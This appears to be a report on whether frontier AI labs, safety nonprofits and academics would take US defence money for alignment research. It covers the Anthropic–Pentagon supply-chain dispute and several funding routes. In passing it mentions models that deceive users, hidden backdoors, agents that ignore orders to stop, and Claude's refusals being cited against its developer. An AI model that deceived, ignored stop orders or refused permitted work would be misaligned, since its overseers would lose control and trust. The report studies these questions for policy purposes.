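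In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

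On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. The department's spokesman said it had "no interest" in the uses Anthropic feared, which were mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who could forbid a use. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that no supplier would hold a veto over the department.

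He gave the company until 5pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. Judge Lin later noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

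The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling, reports that Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

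Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The results were opposite.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
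| Position in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for a rehearing |

Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Before the ruling, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

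The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military supplies during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. In September its majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

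The two courts also drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. This appears to be an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin regarded it as a minor problem because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it.

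Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

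Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Contractors don't have to remove Claude until a contracting officer instructs them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company forbade battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two restrictions Anthropic had insisted on keeping in the negotiations.

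### What the dispute means for research

The dispute does not show that Anthropic objects to defence work in general. The company went through 18 months of vetting for a clearance, signed the 2025 agreement and let the department use Claude in offensive cyber operations. The dispute is also poor evidence about the other labs, because Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

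A research project could also avoid the disagreement, because a lab and DARPA can look for signs of deception inside a model without first agreeing on autonomous weapons. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the department by arguing that it can't rely on a "mission-critical" supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. This is a serious argument about a model that soldiers depend on in combat, but it is much weaker for research. If a lab quit a 12-month interpretability project, the department would lose some findings, but no soldier would lose a tool.

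The exclusion could still affect research in practice. Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, runs the office that oversees DARPA. A programme manager who wanted Anthropic on a team would have to defend the choice to officials who regard the company as a security risk. A university might also be told to stop using Claude on a DARPA contract, which would prevent it from studying one of the leading models. Hegseth's "any lawful use" order covers contracts that buy AI services, so it may not apply to an ordinary research agreement but might apply to one that pays for access to a lab's model.

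The appeals ruling also shows a disagreement about what alignment is for. The majority was concerned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the model might refuse a task the department wanted done. DARPA's AI Forge agenda treats deviation from the operator's intent as the problem to fix, whereas a lab may want some limits to hold even when the operator wants to cross them. DARPA and the lab would agree that a model should not leak secrets or hide a backdoor, but they might disagree about whether a refusal was a fault or a success. An alignment programme that included labs would need to settle this before designing its tests.

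Relations may also be less hostile than the lawsuits suggest. Just after the February announcements, the department was still pursuing a contract and told Anthropic "we are very close here". By August the government was discussing work with the company on Mythos, a newer model. A research partnership could therefore survive a dispute over sales, though a lab would be unwise to rely on that.

### What $1.5 million is worth to a lab

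Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.5 million every 12 minutes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. An AI Forge project could receive at most $1.5 million in the first cycle, and a lab, as a university's partner, would get only part of that.

Spending is a fairer comparison, because Anthropic made an operating loss in the same quarter. Its computing and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of the year, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. The $1.5 million award would cover around half an hour of that. Some of the computing serves customers, but the award would still be tiny compared with the cost of computing for research alone. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025. The award would have covered about 23 minutes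 of them.

Even the $200 million ceiling, spread over two years, would have been only $100 million a year, or about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives as $4.59 billion. Anthropic accepted the agreement anyway, perhaps because a prototype could lead to much larger sales. A research award with an open-source licence is less likely to do that.

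The paperwork for an award could cost a lab more than the award pays. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and annual revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee. An employee who spent three months negotiating the agreement would account for about $1.65 million of revenue, more than the whole award. This figure overstates the company's loss, because sales would continue while that employee was busy. But it explains why a lab might not read the call for proposals.

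Researchers are the scarcer resource. Published counts of Anthropic's safety staff range from 40 to 119, so a project that needed three of them full-time for a year would take between 2.5% and 7.5% of the group. To accept, a research director would have to believe that DARPA's problem was a better use of those three people's time than their current work.

### What could attract a lab

Defence research money could attract labs because the government knows things they don't. Intelligence agencies may know how foreign states try to steal, poison or manipulate AI models, and military units can describe how AI agents fail on old equipment and unreliable networks. A lab with a facility clearance could receive some of this information. The CDAO announcement presented the 2025 awards partly as a way for companies to understand national security needs. The attraction is weaker in AI Forge, because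 its projects are unclassified and a university leads each one.

Influence over standards could be worth more. DARPA wants AI Forge to produce shared tools, common standards and benchmarks credible enough for officials who certify AI systems. If the department required every supplier to pass a test of whether an agent resists manipulation, a lab that had helped to develop the test would understand it early and could make sure it suited its own kind of model. That advantage is a good reason for a lab to take part, but it also means the agency should have somebody else make the final decisions about the test.

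Labs also want the government's goodwill. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) reported that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. Research on making AI controllable is easy to offer because politicians of both parties can support it. But Anthropic's experience suggests that goodwill does not last long. The company had a clearance, a large agreement and, outside the negotiations over restrictions, only positive feedback on Claude's performance, yet it became the first American AI lab that the department tried to exclude.

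### What could keep a lab away

The terms on publication and ownership may put a lab off, particularly if it has to release a tool that depends on secrets about its models. Its staff may also object. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to help the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage. Some resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts.

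These protests were about military operations, and staff might not object as strongly to research on hidden backdoors. DARPA began GARD in 2019, the year after the Maven protest, and Google Research still contributed to it. The 2024 letter also didn't stop Google from dropping its weapons pledge a few months later. Staff opposition is therefore a real problem for a lab but probably wouldn't stop it from taking the money, especially if the work is defensive and the results are public. Safety researchers could be more reluctant than other staff, since many joined a lab because they worry about how people will use AI. A lab could deal with this by asking for volunteers.

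Alignment research also exposes weaknesses in a lab's models. A useful project might show that a lab's best model deceives users in one case out of 50. Customers and rivals could read the paper, and the rivals' own models might be worse but not have been through the same test. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, so a damaging result could also affect its share price.

The supply chain case gives labs a further reason for caution, because the government used a record of Claude's refusals as evidence against its developer. A lab might fear that a detailed study of when its model disobeys would be used the same way. An agency could reduce this fear by agreeing in advance that officials may not use a project's findings in purchasing decisions, or by testing several labs' models and publishing the results together. But it could hardly promise to ignore a dangerous flaw in a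 system that soldiers were using.

### Would public money pay for work that labs would do anyway?

Suppose a lab plans to spend $10 million on monitoring AI agents, and DARPA gives it $1.5 million for the same work. If the lab still spends $10 million in total, the public has paid for no additional research. More generally, if a lab cuts its own spending by a fraction *d* of an award *A*, the new research is worth

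(1 − *d*)*A*

Nobody has measured *d* for alignment, but it could easily be close to 1 for a rich lab. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so a lack of money can't be stopping it from running another interpretability project. If the constraint is researchers, a government award would mostly move them from one project to another. The public would gain only if DARPA's project was more useful than the one they left, or if the agreement required the lab to share results it would otherwise have kept private.

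DARPA addresses this worry in its case for AI Forge, arguing that companies neglect problems with no commercial payoff. The table gives a rough judgement of how well this argument holds for five of the June challenges.

| Research challenge | Why a lab might pay for it anyway | What it might leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Containing AI agents in secure sandboxes | Its own agents can do damage | Agents that handle several levels of classified data |
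| Correcting an agent while it runs | Customers want agents they can steer | Correction without disrupting a fast military operation |
| Explaining long-term failures without access to the model's internals | Weak reason, since a lab can look inside its own models | Tools for outsiders who can't |
| Protecting models that keep learning after release | Customers want models that adapt | Defence against an enemy who feeds a model false data for months |
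| Measuring resistance to attack | A good score helps sales | A test that is credible for rivals' models too |

Most of the neglected work is either specifically military or useful mainly to people outside the labs. Public funding would probably displace a good deal of private spending on basic methods of containing an AI agent, but much less on independent tests, because no lab has a strong reason to build a fair test of its competitors.

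DARPA also hopes that labs will later invest in the research that AI Forge starts. That makes sense if uncertainty puts labs off, because a lab might pay to develop a method once a university has shown that it works. It makes less sense if there are no customers for the method, because it would then be a poor investment even if it worked.

The department could solve that problem through its purchasing. If it refused to buy any AI agent that could not contain classified information, agreements like those of 2025, worth up to $200 million, would give labs a financial incentive to work on containment. This requirement would probably influence their research more than a $1.5 million award, although it would do little for problems that the military doesn't need to solve.

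## Would safety nonprofits and academic researchers bid?

Many academics and some safety nonprofits would probably bid for defence-funded alignment research, provided they could publish the results. A $1.5 million award matters much more to them than to a frontier lab, and some nonprofits already work for governments in Europe. But their records don't show whether they would accept money from the US Department of Defense. Surveys suggest that AI researchers' willingness depends heavily on how the military would use the work.

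### What nonprofits have said and done

METR has accepted money from public bodies but takes none from AI companies. Donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds pay for most of its work. It has also received money from Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income by giving technical help to the European AI Office. It refuses donations made or directed by frontier lab employees, but it uses a lot of free access to AI companies' models.

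METR explicitly rules out one source of money, but its account of its funding doesn't rule out defence agencies. The account also lists no US defence award. METR may have turned such money down, but it may equally never have looked for it or never have found a suitable call for proposals.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems fail under attack and how they deceive people, has a different policy on industry money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the nonprofit's principal supporters for 2025, including the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier labs. No defence agency is on the list, but a small federal subaward might have been left off.

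FAR.AI says it wants to work with government agencies while keeping its independence. It also won the lead role in a consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the EU's AI Act, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures trends in AI, lists work for the British government's science department, xAI and Anthropic. It calls partnerships with governments an important part of its mission.

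These three organisations are clearly willing to work with governments, and FAR.AI can apparently lead an official project. But helping a regulator limit the risks of AI is much closer to a safety nonprofit's purpose than helping an army use AI, so their European work is only weak evidence that they would accept defence money.

Lists of winners are weak evidence too. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced the first awards in its Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. UW–Madison News' *5 projects at UW–Madison aimed at transforming science and energy with AI* (2026) reports 278 awards, to 168 universities, 87 national laboratories, 19 companies and four nonprofits. These figures seem to count awards by type of recipient rather than separate institutions, because they add up to 278 even though the University of Wisconsin–Madison won five awards and MIT won six.

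On that reading, nonprofits won 1.4% of the awards. The count excludes unsuccessful applicants, so it doesn't show whether nonprofits can't compete or don't want to. Their four awards would be a 50% success rate if they submitted eight applications, but only 1% if they submitted 400. The programme also funds subjects such as fusion energy and mineral extraction, so a group like METR had little reason to apply.

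### How defence money compares with philanthropy

Funders committed $30 million to FAR.AI in 2025, which is 20 times the first cycle's cap for an AI Forge project. FAR.AI would get less than a whole project's funding, because a nonprofit can only take part as a university's partner. A smaller nonprofit or a professor with one expiring grant would have a much stronger reason to apply.

Philanthropic money can also last longer. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and to offer them competitive, long-term jobs. AI Forge's projects last 12 months and the first Genesis awards last nine, which is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, writes in an online post that hiring is the main limit on its research, and that fundraising partly limits hiring because AI companies pay so much. A series of one-year awards would help with salaries but make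 it harder to promise anyone a job after the project ended.

One advantage of government money is that researchers can apply for it through an open federal call with published criteria. FAR.AI also gives grants to outside researchers, using $12 million from Open Philanthropy, but *Grantmaking*, its page about the programme, explains that it considers only people nominated by trusted experts, because it can't assess many applications. This excludes good researchers whom those experts don't know.

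Speed is harder to compare. The Department of Energy invited Genesis proposals in March 2026 and announced the winners on 22 July, about four months later. The open DARPA call in the earlier example could take seven and a half months. A foundation isn't bound by federal competition rules, so it could decide in a few weeks, but it doesn't have to.

The two sources also attach different conditions. A foundation can pay for an organisation's general costs and let it change direction, whereas DARPA buys a defined piece of work and can stop paying for it between phases. The freedom to change direction may be worth more than the extra money to a nonprofit whose best ideas often come from unexpected results. But a foundation can lose interest in a field just as a government can, and FAR.AI gives this as one reason for having several funders.

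### What AI researchers say about defence work

Three surveys give some idea of how AI researchers and software engineers feel about military work.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | March–May 2020 | AI staff at US companies | 160 |
| RAND | December 2020–April 2021 | Engineers at technology and defence companies, and graduates of leading computer science universities | 1,178 |
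| University College London | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers in at least 92 countries | 4,260 |

The first comes from *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Aiken, Kagan and Page asked people how they felt about working on an AI project funded by the Department of Defense. Of the 140 who answered that question, 38% felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative.

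The most common reason for doing such work was that the problems were interesting, followed by access to unusual resources. When people gave the best reason against it in their own words, 59% mentioned harm, and the next most common answer was limits on research, such as a ban on publishing.

Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they described one of five imaginary defence contracts to each person and asked whether they would work on it. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing, compared with 42% of the 19 who read about augmented reality headsets for American soldiers in battle. The gap is 44 percentage points, but with groups this small the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 70 points. Whether the project served only the United States or also its allies made no significant difference.

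Alignment research falls somewhere between these two projects. A majority said they would be more willing if the money paid only for basic research, and about 40% said the same of defensive projects. An open study of how models form goals would count as basic research, and detecting backdoors would count as defensive. A project to make a targeting system follow orders more reliably would be much more like the headsets.

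People who already liked the idea of defence work worried more about security clearances and underfunded projects, while those who disliked it worried overwhelmingly about how the department would use the results. Only 6% of those who disliked it chose clearances as a serious drawback. An agency that simplifies its security rules may therefore attract more of the willing researchers but change few of the others' minds.

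RAND, a research institute, found a similar pattern. According to CSET's comparison of the two surveys, most of RAND's respondents were comfortable with using AI to audit payments, help after natural disasters or intercept unmanned weapons. But 71% were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force without supervision. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reports that at least a third of the respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses. RAND didn't ask whether respondents would do such work themselves, and someone may accept that the army needs a tool without wanting to build it.

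Neither survey is strong evidence about safety researchers. About 4% of the people invited responded to CSET's survey, and about 1% to RAND's. Aiken and colleagues left national defence out of some invitations and got a similar response rate, which is mildly reassuring, but the people who responded may still have had unusual views. An article on CSET's website adds that the survey doesn't show the views of people with the power to accept defence contracts. Both surveys also predate the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which could have made researchers more wary.

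*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the newest survey, is better evidence about academics because 77% of its respondents worked at universities or research organisations. It asked how governments should change their funding for different kinds of AI. Respondents clearly favoured health care and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. About 4% of the people invited gave usable answers. The survey's 7.6% response rate is higher because it counts everyone who began the survey.

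A researcher who prefers spending on health might still accept a defence grant. The question was also about military AI, and a professor might oppose more spending on that but welcome defence money for interpretability. Only 4.0% of those who described their greatest worry about AI mentioned alignment and control, and 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Alignment specialists are therefore a small part of the field, and their views could differ a lot from the average.

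### Reasons to bid

The military will use AI whether or not safety researchers help. A group that worries about uncontrollable agents may therefore prefer that military systems use its methods. The person who shared DARPA's invitation to AI Forge on LessWrong gave this reason, calling the programme "a crucial step" towards getting alignment research into government and military applications. In the CSET survey, people who felt positive about defence work also saw the chance to influence the department as a benefit.

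This argument is fairly strong for a method that prevents accidents and weak for anything that depends on the military's choices. A university can show that an agent ignores orders to stop, and officers have good reason to want that fixed. But a research award doesn't let the university decide where the army deploys the repaired agent. Anthropic had a much larger agreement and a product the department wanted, but still couldn't keep its two restrictions.

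Money is another reason. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, cite an estimate that the potential value of the department's AI-related spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023, or 95% of the federal total. They oppose military funding, but the figures show why researchers find it hard to avoid. Potential value is not money spent, though, and AI-related spending covers far more than research. The amount available for alignment is much smaller, as AI Forge's $1.5 million cap suggests.

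Defence money could also make a nonprofit less dependent on a few foundations. Barnes admits that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and an additional funder would reduce the power of each existing one. For a nonprofit that spends $7 million a year, a $700,000 award would be useful protection against the loss of a donor, but a $4 million award would make it more dependent on DARPA than it had been on any other funder.

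The department also has its own interests. It regards Anthropic as a supply chain risk, so if a nonprofit took the department's money and then published a harsh assessment of Claude, readers might reasonably wonder whether the funding had influenced it. If the assessment was favourable, the nonprofit might worry about its next award. METR's ban on company money would not address either problem. A nonprofit could reduce the risk by taking defence money only for work on general methods and using other funds to assess particular companies.

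The access to models and computing that DARPA (2026) promises gives universities a stronger reason to bid than it gives a nonprofit like METR, which already gets free access from the labs. AI Forge's access also depends on frontier companies, so both kinds of organisation would still need the labs' cooperation.

### Reasons to refuse

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who work at the Université de Montréal and the AI institute Mila, want researchers to refuse military funding where they can, even for basic research. They start from the scholar Michael Rothberg's idea of "implicated subjects", people who help to sustain a harmful system, or benefit from it, without controlling it. Rothberg places them between the people who do harm and their victims. On this view, an AI researcher who never designs a weapon still contributes knowledge to the people who do, and gets money and status in return.

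They then argue that the label "basic research" doesn't break this connection. They rely partly on *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, 2024), which analyses the department's calls for proposals from 2007 to 2023. The criteria for judging proposals in some basic research calls included whether the work would build long-term relationships between academics and the department, or train students "for the defense workforce". Widder concludes that the label shelters researchers from moral questions about what the military might do with their work.

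Calls for proposals show what officials hoped to get, but not how much the money changed the research. Still, AI Forge fits the pattern, because DARPA wants it to encourage an exchange of talent between universities, companies and government. A professor who took part would serve that aim even if the project produced only an open tool for reading a model's internal states.

The best reply to researchers who refuse military funding is that refusing doesn't keep their research from the military. If a professor publishes the same tool with a foundation grant instead, an army can download it the next day. Refusal makes a practical difference only if it changes which problems researchers study, whom they train, or how normal it seems to work for the military. Those effects are real, but smaller and slower than people might expect from a refusal. This reply won't persuade someone who thinks it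 is wrong to be paid by a military at all, because that objection doesn't depend on the consequences.

A harder problem for safety researchers is that better alignment could lead the military to use more AI. DARPA expects AI Forge's research to speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. If an agency carries out *n* missions with AI and a share *r* of them goes wrong, the number of accidents is

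*n* × *r*

Suppose 1,000 missions have a failure rate of 2%, which gives 20 accidents. If research halves the failure rate and commanders respond by flying 3,000 missions, there are 30 accidents, even though each mission is safer. The research would instead reduce accidents if the extra missions would have happened anyway, or if they replaced more dangerous missions flown without AI. Reducing accidents also doesn't address objections to the harm a military intends.

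Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia suggest seeking money elsewhere, including from civilian government science programmes, professional societies and trustworthy foundations. This advice is difficult to follow with AI Forge, because its sponsors include Cyber Command as well as the NSF, a civilian agency. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia suggest that researchers who can't avoid military money examine how their work serves military agendas and look for ways to "sabotage" those agendas collectively. A researcher who planned such sabotage could hardly sign a research agreement in good faith, so declining the award would be more honest.

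Practical objections may put off more people than moral ones. Publication limits, nationality rules and compliance costs all discourage bids, particularly from small nonprofits with foreign researchers. Terms vary, so a group can wait for an unclassified grant, and a university partner can handle much of the paperwork, but the nationality rules are harder to avoid.

Some academics are freer to refuse than others. Administrators and professors decide whether to take part in AI Forge, but a doctoral student may run most of the experiments. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia accept that early-career researchers have fewer choices than tenured professors, and that foreign students may take greater risks if they protest. The number of participating institutions, 129, is therefore a poor guide to how many of their researchers would willingly do the work. A professor who wins an award could ask students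 whether they want to join and pay those who don't from another grant, if there is one.

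## How else could an agency fund labs and nonprofits?

An agency can pay a nonprofit through a university, negotiate a special agreement with a company, offer a prize, or work with a lab without paying it. These routes avoid many of the practical obstacles in a standard defence contract, but the funder is still a defence agency. Two British programmes give some idea of who applies when the funder is civilian.

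### Joining somebody else's award

For a small nonprofit, the easiest route is usually a subaward, because the lead organisation assembles the proposal and sends the invoices. Eight of the 11 teams that built systems for DARPA's Explainable AI programme named a total of 21 partners: 19 universities, a software company and an Army institute. None was a safety nonprofit, but Raytheon BBN used a technique from an MIT group, which shows that specialists can do central work without leading a team.

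Federal rules on foreign ties, controlled unclassified information (CUI) and the government's licence to inventions still apply to a nonprofit funded through a subaward. A defence contractor may also have to pass on to the nonprofit the ban on releasing unclassified information. Grant money received through a prime recipient counts towards the nonprofit's threshold for a single audit.

Under the federal rules for grants, a subaward is also fairly cheap for the project. Suppose a university with a 50% overhead rate passes $400,000 to a nonprofit. The university can charge overhead on only the first $50,000, so the subaward uses $425,000 of the budget. Spending $400,000 on the university's own researchers would use $600,000. The professor can therefore buy more research by bringing in a nonprofit, though the university's administration collects less overhead.

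But the nonprofit depends heavily on the prime. The NSF says in its terms for X-Labs, a new funding initiative, that it will have no contractual relationship with a prime's subcontractors. If the prime changed direction and cut the nonprofit's share, the nonprofit would have to argue with the prime, because it would have no agreement with the agency.

### Other transaction agreements

An agency can use an other transaction agreement only if Congress has given it the power to do so. For defence prototypes, that power comes from section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code. Congress wanted to attract companies that avoid ordinary defence contracts, so it attached conditions. ExecutiveGov reports that a prototype project in IARPA's newest programmes must meet at least one of these three:

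- A non-traditional defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part.
- All the significant participants outside the federal government are small businesses or non-traditional contractors.
- Non-federal sources pay at least a third of the cost.

A non-traditional contractor is, broadly, one that has not worked in the past year on a defence contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards, which mostly affect large contractors. A frontier lab could therefore sell its models to the military and still qualify.

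The conditions give a safety nonprofit some bargaining power. A traditional defence contractor planning a $6 million project on its own would have to find $2 million from non-federal sources. If it gave a nonprofit research institution a significant part in the project, it could ask the government for the full $6 million. The law sets no percentage for "significant", so a nonprofit could qualify with a modest share of the budget if the project depended on its method.

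In April 2026 IARPA announced five AI programmes under these terms through the Emerging Technology Accelerator. The programmes cover circuit design, satellite imagery, coded language, finding where a video was filmed, and assessing neurological conditions from video. None is about alignment, although the imagery programme includes building an AI agent to answer intelligence questions. The accelerator suggests that IARPA wants new kinds of performer, but it is weaker evidence that the agency wants safety research.

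OpenAI and the Department of Defense used this route for their 2025 agreement, which had a ceiling of $200 million. The department committed just under $2 million when it announced the award. A lab that uses this route can avoid the standard accounting and data-rights clauses, but it still has to deal with export controls, clearances for classified work and negotiations over publication.

### NSF's X-Labs

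The NSF has its own authority to make these agreements. In May 2026 it announced $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, which are independent full-time teams that each pursue one technical mission. Any responsible US organisation may apply, starting with a proposal of up to eight pages. The NSF expects to pay a team up to $1.5 million for a preparatory phase of 9 to 12 months. If the team passes a review, it can get up to $50 million a year for two to three years. Funding one team at the maximum for three years would use a tenth of the budget, so the NSF can afford only a small number of large labs.

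An independent safety nonprofit would suit the NSF's original terms unusually well. Those terms require a team to control its own spending, hiring and research direction by the second phase, and to own its intellectual property. A nonprofit with its own board already does most of this. A university group would have to separate from its university, and a team inside a frontier lab would have to leave the company.

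The main obstacle is the subject, since none of the five topics the NSF had announced by November 2026 was alignment. The nearest was "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems". In September the NSF had asked the public to suggest more topics, so alignment could still be added. But the terms exclude technologies that already attract substantial industry or venture capital investment. That could count against interpretability, since start-ups such as Goodfire already have investors.

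Other obstacles remain. According to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility, but leaves key questions unanswered*, citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea can hold junior roles in X-Labs but not senior ones, even if they have dual citizenship. The NSF also pays only after a team meets agreed milestones, so a new nonprofit would need reserves. The first preparatory phase was due to start in December 2026, so it is too early to tell whether X-Labs can attract the people it wants.

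### Prizes

An agency that offers a prize doesn't have to predict which team will succeed. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA and ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a prize competition for AI systems that repair open-source software without human help. *SoK* (2026), a scholarly review of the competition, reports that seven of 42 teams reached the final.

Each finalist won $2 million, according to DARPA (2024). Before the final, DARPA (2025) announced that it would offer another $8.5 million, including $4 million for first place. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* puts the total planned prize money at $29.5 million. The rest went to seven small businesses, which each received $1 million at the start so that they could afford to compete.

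ExecutiveGov reported that the winning team included people from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and a South Korean research university. The teams' systems found 77% of the flaws and repaired 61% in the final, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal, according to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied the contest with model credits. According to DARPA, each donated $350,000 in credits for the final, or $50,000 per team. Infosecurity Magazine reports over $1 million per company, but it may have confused each lab's donation with the combined total of $1.05 million. Either way, the labs gave a small share of the credits they could provide, and they didn't have to assign a research team for two years.

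A nonprofit competing for a prize doesn't have to price a federal proposal or prove its reputation to reviewers, but it usually has to pay for the work first. If it spends $400,000 on its entry for a $2 million semifinal prize, it needs a 20% chance of winning to break even, and 7 winners out of 42 is only about 17%. The chance of winning more in the final raises the expected return, but a nonprofit that can't afford to lose $400,000 shouldn't enter without an advance like the one the small businesses got.

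ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that all seven finalists also agreed to release their systems under open-source licences. This requirement would suit a nonprofit that publishes everything better than a lab with secrets to protect.

A prize also needs a reliable score. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge could plant flaws in software and count how many each system found. An agency could run a similar contest for finding hidden backdoors. TrojAI's public leaderboard was close to this, but had no prize money. If a prize were for detecting bad goals that a model had developed by itself, the judges would have no known answers to score against, so a large sum might go to whichever team was best at satisfying them.

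### Agreements without payment

A lab with little interest in a research award may still let the government test its models for free. CAISI's predecessor made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

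NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Labs often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which helps evaluators see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and cover some joint research.

These agreements address lack of access to closed models, the obstacle that funding does least to remove. They also continued through a serious political dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* lists Anthropic among the participants in May 2026, when the Department of Defense was trying to exclude the company as a supply chain risk.

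Unpaid agreements do much less for nonprofits, which can't use them to pay salaries. Experts from across the government may join the evaluations, but an outside researcher doesn't gain access just because CAISI has it. An agency could fund a nonprofit to develop a test and ask CAISI to run it on the labs' models. The nonprofit would learn how its test performed without handling the models, though the lab and CAISI would have to agree on which results the nonprofit could publish.

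Because the agreements are voluntary, they also depend on trust. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A lab might hesitate to hand over an unreleased model if it thought officials would use the results in a political dispute.

### Who applied to Britain's Alignment Project?

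Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Academic institutions, nonprofits and companies in any country could apply, subject to background checks. The project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so about one application in 13 succeeded.

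The fund had grown to £27 million by then, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Divided equally among the 60 projects, that would be £450,000 each. The projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, while applicants came from 42.

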